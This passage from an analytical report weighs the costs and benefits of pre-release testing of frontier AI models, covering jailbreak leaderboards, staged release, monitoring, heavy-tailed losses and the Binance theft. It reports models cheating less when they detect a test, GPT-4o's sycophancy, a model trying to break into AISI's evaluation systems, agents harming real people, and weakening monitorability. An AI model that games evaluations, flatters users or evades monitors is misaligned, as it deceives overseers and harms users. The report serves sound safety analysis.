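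The developer can make this estimate better than an outside analyst can. It can see which customers cancelled, reduced their use or stopped negotiating after an incident, and ask them why. It can also compare customers who used the affected product with similar customers who did not, although this would miss people who lost trust in the company as a whole. Until developers publish such comparisons, the 1% is only an assumption. A developer that includes reputation in its total cost should check whether the case for more testing still holds without it.

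## Does testing before release prevent later losses?

A test saves money only at the end of a chain of events. The model has a fault, the test detects it, the developer acts on the result, and the repair costs less than the loss it avoids. If the test misses the fault or the developer ignores the result, the developer may end up paying for both the test and the incident. For a single fault, the expected saving is the product of these steps:

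expected saving = p × q × a × (r × L − k)

Here p is the probability that the model has the fault, q is the probability that the test detects it, and a is the probability that the developer then acts. L is the expected loss if nobody repairs the fault, r is the share of L that the repair removes, and k is the cost of the repair, including the cost of any delay.

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of a serious fault, which would cause an expected loss of $100 million (these figures are invented). A test before release detects the fault 60% of the time, and the developer acts on 70% of detections. The repair costs $5 million and removes 80% of the loss, for a net saving of $75 million. The expected saving from the test is therefore 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.7 × $75 million, or $6.3 million. Multiplying only the chance of the fault by the loss would overstate the saving at $20 million.

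Acting on test results more often can increase the saving more than improving the test. Raising the chance of acting on a detected problem from 70% to 95% would add about $2.3 million, compared with about $1.6 million for raising detection from 60% to 75%. The first change might require only a rule about who can stop a launch.

The formula leaves out false alarms. If the test also reports a fault in 10% of models that don't have one, and the developer acts on those reports as often as on correct ones, needless repairs cost an average of $280,000. That cost is small here only because the repair is cheap.

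### Do faults cost more to fix later?

People who favour early testing often claim that a fault costs up to 100 times more to fix late than early. The software engineer Barry Boehm published evidence for this in 1976 and in his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*. Using data from large systems at companies such as IBM and Bell Labs, he showed that the cost of a fix rose about 100-fold between the first stages of a project and delivery. The rise was smaller for small projects. The usual explanation is that later work builds on earlier work, so changing one sentence of a specification may mean rewriting hundreds of lines of code and their tests.

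*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) found that nearly every citation for the claim that issues get harder to resolve the later they are addressed led back to Boehm's book or his related work. One paper listed nine sources for the size of this effect, but only Boehm's book used data from real projects. Several of the others used made-up examples.

They then looked for the effect in 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, whose developers had logged their working time by the minute. Faults that arose before development began took a median of 10 minutes to resolve during design inspection and 11 minutes during system testing, much later in the project. The only statistically reliable increase, from 8 to 24 minutes, was for planning faults that were not resolved until programmers tested individual pieces of code.

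These were mostly small projects, typically with a team of six or seven people and lasting about two months. All of them used a management method designed to catch mistakes early. The data also stop before delivery, so the study did not measure the cost of repairs after release. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older studies found steep increases well before delivery, so a strong effect should have been visible in their data too. They accept that the effect may still exist in very large systems. At one workshop, participants from Toshiba and IBM reported that fixes after delivery cost 137 and 117 times as much as early ones on large projects, but the raw data are not available.

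As in Boehm's large systems, early decisions about a frontier model, such as what data to train on, affect everything that follows, and the developer can't reverse them without retraining. But the developer has already made those decisions by the time it tests a finished model, and retraining costs about the same the week before release as the week after. If Boehm's curve applies to AI, it therefore supports testing during training, when changes are still cheap.

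The flat curve in Menzies and colleagues' data is the closer analogy for the choice between finding a fault just before release and just after. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can add a filter or return to an older version within hours. This does not apply to a developer that has published the model's weights.

Both sets of evidence concern the cost of repair, which may be a small part of the total. Suppose a repair costs $2 million before or after release, but finding the fault after release also leads to $48 million in compensation and lost business. The total cost is then 25 times what it would have been if the fault had been found before release. That ratio depends on how much harm happens before someone notices the fault, so it can't be calculated from software engineering multipliers.

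### FAR.AI's comparison of safeguards

The best recent evidence that safety work provides protection comes from FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard*. In July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested how well the safeguards of four leading models withstood jailbreaks. They collected 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. A computer chose 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced attacker designed the other 500.

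Each attack had to get a model to help with harmful requests in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. The researchers wrote 72 requests for each area. They first tried every attack on eight of these requests, and only attacks that succeeded on at least four went on to larger sets. An attack that succeeded on at least 75% of the full 72 counted as a "universal jailbreak", a method an attacker could reuse for almost any request in that area.

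This design required far fewer attempts. Trying all 1,500 attacks on all 360 requests would have taken 2.16 million attempts across the four models. The first stage took 240,000, and only the attacks that passed it needed further attempts.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
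| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

For cyberattacks alone, an attacker could find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 for $24, according to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The researchers never found one for the two strongest models, so the $14,000 figure for those models is a lower limit on the cost. With no successes in 1,000 random attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000.

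All these prices are for an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools. The researchers also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which can work better against strong safeguards. Their automatic graders missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks in a human-checked sample, so the true counts may be higher. The researchers did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate.

Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards to more than a year of work on several layers of defence, such as filters on users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic introduced its layered filters with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI followed with similar defences that July. The methods were public, so other developers could have copied them. Progress in one area did not necessarily carry over to the rest. The expert attackers found ten universal jailbreaks for biological threats on Grok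 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better in the other four areas.

Greater capability alone seems to do little to make models harder to jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk for FAR.AI, Davies reported that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks. The time needed to jailbreak some models had nevertheless risen from ten minutes to seven hours over six months. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found a similar 40-fold improvement between model generations, according to the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Its testers still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tried.

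The comparison supports spending on safeguards more directly than spending on tests, because tests only show where the gaps are. The four companies differ in many ways besides effort, and none has published what its safeguards cost, so the results do not show how much protection another $1 million would buy.

It is also unclear how many incidents the safeguards prevent. A price of $14,000 might deter a hobbyist but is unlikely to deter a government. Timm and colleagues point out that an attacker who fails with one model can try a weaker one. The first developer then avoids the loss, but the public does not.

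Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards against chemical weapons misuse. In November 2026 it was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 13% chance of getting past Astra's safeguards at least once and a 44% chance with Neon, so a low failure rate on one attempt may not be low enough. These figures don't show how much Google has improved since July, because FAR.AI's measure is too different.

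### Do developers act on the results?

Some developers have held back models because of concerns about them. An unnamed leading developer delayed a launch until it could add stronger biological and cyber safeguards, according to FAR.AI's announcement. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic decided in early 2026 not to release its latest Mythos model to the public because of concerns about it. Both companies gave up short-term sales. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so the losses they avoided remain a guess.

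Other developers leave known faults in place. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that a jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The jailbreak was publicly available, so DeepSeek could have tried it on the new model at almost no cost. Either the company did not run this test or it released the model despite the result. A larger testing budget would not necessarily have solved either problem, just as more tests would not have helped OpenAI act on its warnings before the Hugging Face breach.

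OpenAI's best-known release mistake involved a missing test and a warning that the company overruled. On 25 April 2025, it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that the new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered them and agreed with bad ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

In an account published that May, OpenAI said the update had done well in its standard evaluations and that users in small trials had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy that could have confirmed this. OpenAI released the update based on the positive evaluations and user trials, and later called that the wrong decision.

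Running the same evaluations for another month would probably have produced the same good scores. OpenAI needed a test for a fault those evaluations didn't cover, or a rule that gave more weight to the experts' doubts. Either would have cost far less than a level 1 audit. The company has since said it will treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the metrics are good.

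The case also shows that a developer can repair some faults quickly after release. OpenAI already had the previous version, so it could stop the flattery without retraining. It has not published the cost of the episode.

### What tests miss

A fault may also stay hidden because the model behaves differently during a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Anthropic's models on an artificial task where they could cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%.

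The experiment took only a couple of days and this comparison used a single environment, so peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds more widely, a developer whose tests are easy to recognise could underestimate the rate of cheating almost fivefold, and so might release a model that it would otherwise have repaired.

Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's safety evaluations with their behaviour in similar situations during real use. The evaluations measured how agents responded to things like warnings and restrictions during long tasks. All six models did worse in the evaluations. A developer that assumed those scores reflected real use might pay for repairs it did not need, or delay a model that was ready.

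Hsu and Arnesen found that telling a model it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's purpose moved its scores substantially, and a correct purpose moved them in the opposite direction from a wrong one. This may explain peralice's result, since the added line revealed that the benchmark measured behaviour. Because the error can raise or lower a score, a developer cannot correct for it by adding a fixed margin to every score. OpenAI has started to track the gap for its own models.

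Some tests miss faults because they are too narrow. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) showed this with four older models. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70% to 75% of questions about potentially dangerous chemistry correctly, so a test of knowledge alone would have rated them about equally dangerous. But GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests based on those questions, while o1 complied with fewer than 15%. A test of compliance alone would make a model that knows little look as safe as one whose dangerous knowledge is behind a good filter, even though the second would be more dangerous if someone broke the filter.

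Other tests are too small to show all that a model can do. Researchers at a FAR.AI event heard that evaluators often give a model only a fraction of the computing power it has in real use (*Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*, 2026). An agent that fails to break into a network in an hour of testing might succeed when a customer lets it run for a week.

Testing whether a model would try to escape human control is especially hard. Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring this, and that good scores on a company's alignment benchmarks may mean only that training taught the model to do well on them. Nobody has a reliable estimate of q, the chance of detection, for this kind of fault, so a developer that put 60% in the formula would be making the number up.

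Evaluators may miss some of the cheating in their own tests even when they look for it. AISI built a monitor to detect cheating and treats the number of cases it finds as a minimum. In one case, AISI had set up a hacking task incorrectly, so that no model could solve it. The model being tested ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

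In August 2026, AISI reported a later, more serious incident in which agents in one of its hacking evaluations had taken sustained action against real people. It paused its riskiest hacking evaluations, then tightened controls on internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered the design of its tests. It was ready to resume most of its evaluations around the start of October (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). The cost of testing should include the harm and the interruption as well as the ordinary fees.

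Testing a finished model just before release also comes too late to prevent some incidents, such as the Hugging Face breach. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge while developers are still building their models.

### Staged release and live monitoring

Money that a developer spends on testing can't go to live monitoring or to staged release, in which the developer gives the model to a small group first and widens access if nothing goes wrong.

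Staged release is much better than testing at finding rare faults. Suppose a model makes a certain mistake in one conversation out of 100,000. For a 95% chance of seeing it, a tester needs about 300,000 runs, which would cost $6 million at $20 each. If the developer instead releases the model to a group that has a million conversations a day, the mistake will occur about ten times on the first day.

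Whether that is a good trade depends on the cost of each mistake. If each mistake is a wrong answer about a refund and costs $500, ten of them cost $5,000, and it would be foolish to spend $6 million to find the fault before release. If each mistake costs $10 million, the first day costs $100 million, and the test is cheap by comparison. A developer can therefore leave small, reversible faults to a staged release and reserve expensive testing for faults that could do great harm the first time they occur.

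In a staged release, someone still has to notice the mistake. Trial users gave OpenAI's sycophantic update good ratings, so a wider trial that relied on the same ratings might only have made OpenAI more confident. Staged release also works poorly against misuse, because a developer that starts with a few trusted partners may learn little about what criminals will do with the model.

Live monitoring can catch faults that nobody thought to test for, but it costs money for as long as the model runs. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system that passes suspicious behaviour up to an investigating agent and then to people, who can step in before an incident grows.

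A test is worth less when monitoring is better. In the example at the start of this section, the test saved an expected $6.3 million. If monitoring stops 80% of the loss, L falls from $100 million to $20 million and the test saves only about $900,000, because the repair costs the same but prevents much less harm. A developer that estimates the savings from testing and monitoring separately and then adds them will count some of the same incidents twice.

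Monitoring may be getting less reliable, though. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that many monitoring methods are new and that researchers poorly understand how well they work. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving model were weakening, some faster than they had expected. One reason is that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, as AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes.

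Weaker monitoring makes a test more valuable only if the test does not depend on the same evidence. If monitoring stopped only half of the loss instead of 80%, the test in the example would save about $2.9 million, more than three times what it saves at 80%. But testers also read the model's reasoning, and a model that reveals less of it to a monitor will also reveal less to them. If this reduced the test's chance of detecting the fault from 60% to 30%, the saving would fall to about $1.5 million.

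Testing and monitoring also depend on each other, because a developer has to test a monitor before relying on it, and what the monitor finds in real use can suggest new tests. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* treats audits before release, monitoring during use and investigations after an incident as parts of the same job. A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot watch what people do with their own copies or limit access once a problem appears, so testing before release is its main chance to find a fault in time.

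### Incidents avoided per dollar

No study measures how many incidents a dollar of frontier evaluation prevents. FAR.AI's dollar figures are the attacker's costs. Developers have delayed or restricted some models because of concerns, but these examples don't show what would have gone wrong otherwise.

Directly comparing heavily tested models with lightly tested ones would require far more models than exist. If heavier testing cut the yearly chance of a serious incident from 10% to 5%, researchers would need more than 400 model-years of use for each group to detect the difference reliably. The developers that test most may also monitor better and report incidents more openly, so they could appear to have more incidents than competitors that test less.

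Researchers could still measure parts of the chain. A developer could deliberately train a fault into a copy of a model, ask testers who don't know about it to look for problems, and count how often they find it, which would give an estimate of q for that kind of fault. OpenAI similarly checks its monitoring against recorded incidents and simulated attacks. Developers could also publish how often a test result led them to change or delay a model, which would give an estimate of a. It is harder to measure how much is lost when a developer doesn't act on a test result.

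## How uncertain are the later costs, and can they be traced to a model?

A developer needs to know both how often its tests work and how large the losses they prevent would be. Past incidents are a poor guide to the size of those losses, because a few very large losses can outweigh all the others. Even when a model is involved in a harm, the same harm might have happened without it.

### Why past averages mislead

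The average height of 50 people is a good guide to the average height of the next 50, because nobody is a thousand times as tall as anyone else. Losses differ far more. Anthropic's copyright settlement was about two million times the size of the award against Air Canada. When a few very large losses make up most of the total, statisticians call the losses heavy-tailed, and they often describe them with the Pareto distribution. If the smallest loss is m, the chance that a loss exceeds x is

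P(loss > x) = (m / x)^α

The number α is the tail index, and the lower it is, the more common huge losses are. The mean loss is αm / (α − 1) if α is greater than 1, and infinite otherwise. With a minimum loss of $1 million, the results look like this:

| α | Median loss | Mean loss | Chance that a loss exceeds $1 billion | Share of the mean from losses above $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $1.6 million | $3 million | 1 in 32,000 | 3% |
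| 1.05 | $1.9 million | $21 million | 1 in 1,400 | 71% |
| 0.7 | $2.7 million | Infinite | 1 in 126 | All of it |

The median hardly changes between the first two rows, but the mean rises sevenfold. Suppose α is really 1.05 and an analyst has records of 50 incidents. Losses above $1 billion make up most of the mean, but there is a 97% chance that the records contain none. The average would then be about $6 million, less than a third of the true figure. If the records happened to include one loss of $2 billion, the average would be at least $40 million, which is far too high.

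Nobody has measured α for incidents involving frontier models, but other losses suggest that it could be low. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) collects estimates from many fields. Studies of cyber losses put α at 0.6 to 0.7. A study of banks' operational losses, such as those from fraud and failed systems, found values from 0.7 to 1.2 across eight lines of business, with six below 1.

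Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, found a tail index of about 0.7 for the number of people whose personal details a breach exposed. They point out that with an index this low, the total number exposed grows faster than proportionally with time. Doubling the years of data would multiply the total by about 2.7, so the average per breach keeps rising as the data cover more years.

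The evidence for an infinite mean is inconclusive. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) found that the mean loss was above the median in every category of cyber incident, but only some of its tail estimates were low enough to imply an infinite mean. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) found that hacking breaches at American firms were becoming more heavy-tailed. A Pareto distribution with an upper limit and a lognormal distribution each described these breaches well, and both have finite means.

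No real loss can be infinite, of course, because there is only so much money in the world. Chen and Wang accept this, but argue that infinite-mean models often fit the data better, and that imposing a maximum can give unstable or misleading results. With α at 0.7, for example, a maximum loss of $1 billion gives a mean of $24 million, while a maximum of $100 billion gives $103 million. The analyst's guess about the worst case has quadrupled the estimate without any new data. (A developer can't lose more than it owns, which limits its private cost, but the public has no such limit.)

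### Shared models and changing risks

The lifetime cost formula multiplies the expected number of incidents by the average loss, so it gives the same result whether the losses come one at a time or all at once. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same model, and each has a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million because of it. The expected loss is $10 million a year. If the failures are independent, the yearly total will rarely exceed $20 million. If they all come from one fault in the model, each year has a 99% chance of no loss and a 1% chance of a $1 billion loss, so ten years of records would probably contain no losses.

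*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) argues that this makes the failure of a shared model very hard to insure, because everyone who relies on it can have a claim at the same time. The market is already concentrated, with three providers' models accounting for more than 80% of deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents.

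Trout and colleagues also think that the worst incidents are getting worse. They contrast the invented refund policies of 2022 with the wrongful death cases of 2025, and argue that insurers' usual models, which are based on past claims, will always lag behind the technology. They say the length of the tasks that agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that pace, the agents involved in an incident two years ago could handle tasks only 1/64 as long as today's agents can.

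A rising number of incidents is difficult to interpret because the use of AI is growing quickly too. According to Trout and colleagues, companies' spending on frontier AI more than quadrupled in 2025. If the number of incidents had doubled that year, incidents per dollar spent would have fallen by more than half.

### What incident databases record and miss

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that public collections of AI incidents, such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, are voluntary and not designed to work together. The collections also depend on the press, so they miss incidents that no journalist heard about.

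Incident databases rely on public reports, which affects the kinds of incident they contain. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) sorted 133 incidents that the AI Incident Database recorded between May and November 2025. Misuse accounted for 61% and unreliable outputs for 27%. There were few cases of bias or of "drift", in which a system becomes less accurate as the world changes. Huwyler attributes this to reporting bias, since companies often discover such failures internally and don't publicise them. For example, a bank may be the only one to know that its loan model has become less accurate, whereas a deepfake of a politician is public from the start.

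Reporting bias can make estimates of incident costs too high or too low. Suppose that in one year 990 incidents cost $10,000 each and ten cost $10 million each, for a total of about $110 million. If the press reports all ten large incidents but only 50 of the small ones, the average reported loss is about $1.7 million, 15 times the true average. Multiplying that average by the 60 reported incidents gives about $100 million, slightly below the true total. But an analyst who learned from another source that there had been 1,000 incidents, and multiplied the reported average by that number, would get about $1.7 billion.

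The error can be just as large if a company keeps one big loss quiet. Analysts often estimate α with the Hill estimator, which uses only the largest losses and measures how far they spread out above the smallest one. Suppose the five largest losses are $100 million, $60 million, $30 million, $20 million and $10 million. The estimate of α is 0.85, so the fitted distribution has an infinite mean. If the company with the $100 million loss had settled privately, the other four would give an α of 1.12 and a mean of about $96 million for losses of at least $10 million. Five losses are too few for a reliable estimate, but even a sample of several hundred incidents may have only a handful in its tail.

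### What companies tell their investors

Company filings might fill some of the gaps. American securities rules require listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and companies can be held liable for misleading statements. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) checked whether these filings cover the AI incidents that actually happen.

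The researchers collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. Language models sorted the incidents and the risks in the filings into the same 24 types, and human coders checked samples. For 1,901 incidents, at least one company involved had filed both before and after the event, and the researchers looked for the incident's type of risk in those filings.

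In half of the cases (950), the company did not disclose that type of risk either before the incident or in its next filing. Filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

Disclosure has improved. The share of incidents whose risk type was missing from filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But the test was lenient. A general warning about inaccurate chatbots counted as covering any incident of that type, so a filing that passes may contain nothing a developer could use to estimate a loss.

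Allmendinger and colleagues could see what companies disclosed but not what they paid, so they can't tell whether an undisclosed incident cost the company nothing or cost it something that investors never heard about. Whether a loss is important enough to disclose also depends on the size of the company. A $50 million loss would be trivial to Alphabet, but the same amount would pay for about ten years of level 3 audits.

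The study also leaves out private companies, which until recently included the most relevant ones. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. Anthropic is now listed, so its filings may soon provide evidence that this study could not use.

### How much of a harm is due to the model?

Even a complete record of losses would not show which of them a model caused. Epidemiologists have a similar problem with lung cancer, which some smokers would have developed anyway. They use the attributable fraction, which for AI is the share of a harm's probability that would vanish if the model had not been available:

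attributable fraction = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

The attributable fraction is (p₁ − p₀)/p₁, where p₁ is the probability of the harm with the model and p₀ is the probability without it. If a model raises the yearly chance of a major cyberattack from 5% to 6%, the attributable fraction is one sixth. If the attack would cost $600 million, the model adds $6 million a year to the expected loss. Once an attack has happened, one sixth of the damage, or $100 million, is attributable to the model on average, although nobody can tell whether that particular attack would have happened without it.

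A model can also make an attack more damaging without making it much more likely. If the probability of an attack rises from 5% to 6% and the average loss rises from $500 million to $600 million, the expected loss rises from $25 million to $36 million. The model then accounts for $11 million of the expected loss, or 31%, compared with 17% if only the change in probability is counted.

The value of p₀ depends on what attackers would use if the model were unavailable. Suppose three developers offer equally capable models, and attackers need only one of them. Together the three models raise the risk from 5% to 6%, but removing any one of them would leave it at 6%, so each developer can correctly calculate that its attributable fraction is zero.

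Attributable fractions can also add up to more than 100%. If an attack needs both a careless employee and a badly secured server, removing either would prevent it, so each has an attributable fraction of 100%. Because these fractions are not shares of the loss, dividing the loss between causes requires another rule, such as the Shapley value, which would assign half to each cause in this example.

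### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. American law enforcement agencies blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). North Korea denies it. The theft is an extreme example of a heavy tail. Ari Redbord of the analysis firm TRM Labs said that North Korea had stolen roughly as much in one evening as in the previous six years (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*).

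*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's account. In June, an engineer on Binance's wallet team downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his passwords, but the attackers had already learned who his colleagues were. In September, a fake recruiter approached a second engineer, who went through several interviews and downloaded a coding test containing malware. On 20 October, the attackers used the second engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run the script that emptied the wallets.

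By 3 November, about $2.85 billion of the money had been frozen or intercepted. If Binance recovers all of that, its net loss will be about $3.45 billion. On 2 November, *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack* (Roberts, 2026) put the net loss at about $3.8 billion, because only roughly $2.5 billion had been frozen by then.

People disagree about how much AI contributed to the theft. Changpeng Zhao, Binance's founder, said AI is making hacking "so much easier now" (24/7 Wall St., *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack*, 2026). He told the Oxford Union that the crypto industry suffers three or four hacks a day as AI helps attackers (Ingham, *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day*, 2026). Roberts found no evidence that AI agents carried out the theft directly, but thought its speed suggested the thieves had used AI to improve their methods. Other experts suspect the thieves used AI to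 research targets and deceive employees, though nobody has confirmed this.

Ori Segal, a security executive, takes the opposite view in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. He says the attackers used familiar methods, such as a fake recruiter and a malicious file, and that "none of it required a model". He sees the victim's own AI tool as the new element.

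Zhao and Segal could both be right, because an attack that does not require AI can still be easier with it. Both have a reason to prefer their own explanation. Blaming AI makes Binance's failure look harder to avoid. Segal's company sells a system for detecting suspicious activity on video calls, which is more useful if fake interviews are the main danger. Earlier thefts suggest that p₀ was well above zero. The FBI has linked the same group to the theft of $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, when AI models were much weaker.

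The internal tool is a separate case because the AI belonged to the victim. Suppose, with invented figures, that the attackers had a 60% chance of reaching the wallet developers with the tool and a 50% chance without it. One sixth of the net loss, or $575 million, would be attributable to the tool. If their chance without it was only 10%, the attributable loss would be about $2.9 billion. Investigators may never be able to choose between these figures, partly because the attackers destroyed some of the logs that recorded how they broke in.

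The loss could be traced to at least four parties. The attackers stole the money. An engineer, the user in this case, ran unknown code on his computer. Segal says opening such code on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user can delete afterwards, would have defeated the attack at no cost. Binance, the deployer, decided what its AI tool and its engineers' accounts could do. If the tool ran on another company's model, that company was the developer, but it might have had little chance to prevent the theft because the requests would have come from a real employee's computer. Binance has promised to cover its customers' losses. Whether it could recover any of that money from a developer would depend on contracts and liability law.

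### Harm from the model and harm from skipping a test

The attributable fraction is the share of later costs that would not have occurred without the model. To set a testing budget, a developer has to estimate the share that additional testing would prevent, which is usually smaller.

For the model that adds $6 million a year to the expected loss from cyberattacks, an extra test would prevent about $2 million of that, before the cost of the repair. This uses the rates from the earlier example (60% for detection, 70% for acting on the result and 80% for the repair). A developer that credited the test with the full $6 million would overstate its value threefold.

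Sometimes a model causes all of the harm, but more testing would not prevent any of it. The attack on Hugging Face would not have happened without OpenAI's models, so the attributable fraction was 100%, but the attack took place during a test. In the Binance case, the useful test might have been one that Binance ran on its own tool's permissions, and the cost of that test would appear in the deployer's budget, not the developer's.

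After an incident, investigators could estimate the effect of a skipped test by running it on a stored copy of the model. If the test finds the fault, skipping it may have contributed to the incident, provided the developer would have acted on the result. Investigators would have to use the test as it existed before release, because it is easy to design a test that detects a known fault.

Before release, researchers can run uplift studies, which compare how well people carry out a harmful task with and without a model. Repeating such a study with and without a new safeguard would come closer to estimating how much the safeguard would reduce incident costs. But a study measures success at one task in controlled conditions, and a developer would still have to estimate how many people would attempt to cause the harm outside the study.

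Technical tracing is of limited help. Ziosi and colleagues describe watermarks and other hidden patterns that can identify which model produced a piece of text. A watermark in a fake recruiter's messages could show that a certain model wrote them, but not whether the engineer would also have believed messages written by a person.

### Ranges and simulation

A developer can at least show how uncertain its estimate is by giving a range for each input. Suppose it settles on these figures for a year, all invented:

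| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of serious incidents | 0.1 | 1 |
| Average loss from each | $10 million | $500 million |
| Share of the loss that extra testing removes | 5% | 30% |

Multiplying the low values gives a saving of $50,000, and multiplying the high values gives $150 million. A range this wide is not very helpful, and it exaggerates the uncertainty, because the three inputs are unlikely to all be at their lowest or all at their highest.

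Monte Carlo simulation deals with this problem by picking a random value for each input, calculating the saving, and repeating the process thousands of times. If each range in the table covers 90% of the possibilities, and the inputs are independent and follow lognormal distributions, 90% of the results fall between about $240,000 and $31 million. The median is $2.7 million and the mean is $8.2 million. These results complicate the choice of a budget, because extra testing that cost $5 million would pay for itself in only about a third of the runs, even though the mean saving is higher than $5 million.

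The simulation is only as reliable as its input distributions. If losses follow a Pareto distribution with α below 1, the simulated mean never converges, however many times the simulation is run. Chen and Wang advise using methods based on ranking losses, such as medians and percentiles, whenever an infinite mean is possible.

Percentiles can also leave out the worst losses. Huwyler recommends simulation for AI risks and suggests setting reserves at a level such as the 95th percentile, which losses should exceed in only one year out of 20. If a developer's only risk is a 2% yearly chance of losing $1 billion, the 95th percentile is zero, so the reserve would be zero even though the expected loss is $20 million a year.

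### Experts and scenarios

When there are too few past incidents to learn from, a developer can ask experts to estimate probabilities. Ziosi and colleagues think this may be necessary for rare and severe risks, but say that researchers have done little to establish how to use it for frontier AI or where it fails. The result also depends on how the developer combines the answers. If three experts put the yearly chance of a $1 billion incident at 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the ordinary average is 3.7%, for an expected loss of $37 million. The geometric mean, which is less affected by the highest answer, is 1%, for an expected loss of $10 million. A developer should therefore choose the method before it sees the answers, and publish the individual estimates.

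Experts may find it easier to judge one step of an attack than the whole. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method by Murray and others that breaks a scenario into steps and estimates how likely each would be to succeed without AI. It then uses benchmark results and other evidence to estimate how much AI changes each likelihood, which produces both p₀ and p₁. Suppose an attack has four steps, each with a 50% chance of success without AI and 55% with it. The whole attack's chance of success rises from 6.3% to 9.2%, so AI accounts for almost a third of the risk even though it helps only slightly with each step.

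A scenario can't cover an attack that nobody has imagined, and turning a benchmark score into a probability takes a lot of judgement. Trout and colleagues want insurers to use evaluation scores as a substitute for missing claims data, but Ziosi and colleagues warn that capability tests alone do not measure risk. A model's score on a hacking test may show that it could help with a step of an attack, but not how many attackers will try or how well their targets will defend themselves. Insurers would also need that information to turn a score into a price.

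### Mandatory incident reporting

Better data would help with all of these methods. Trout and colleagues call for mandatory disclosure of severe AI incidents, similar to American rules for cyber incidents, and for a voluntary, anonymous database like the one NASA runs for aviation. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act provides for companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems to the authorities, but not to the public. Regulators could learn from those reports, but outside analysts would still have to rely on the news.

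To support a lifetime cost calculation, an incident report would need to include what the incident cost, how heavily customers were using the model, and which tests the developer had run or skipped. Without the list of tests, even a perfect record of losses would not show what testing could have saved. Reports of near misses would also help, because they are more common than disasters.

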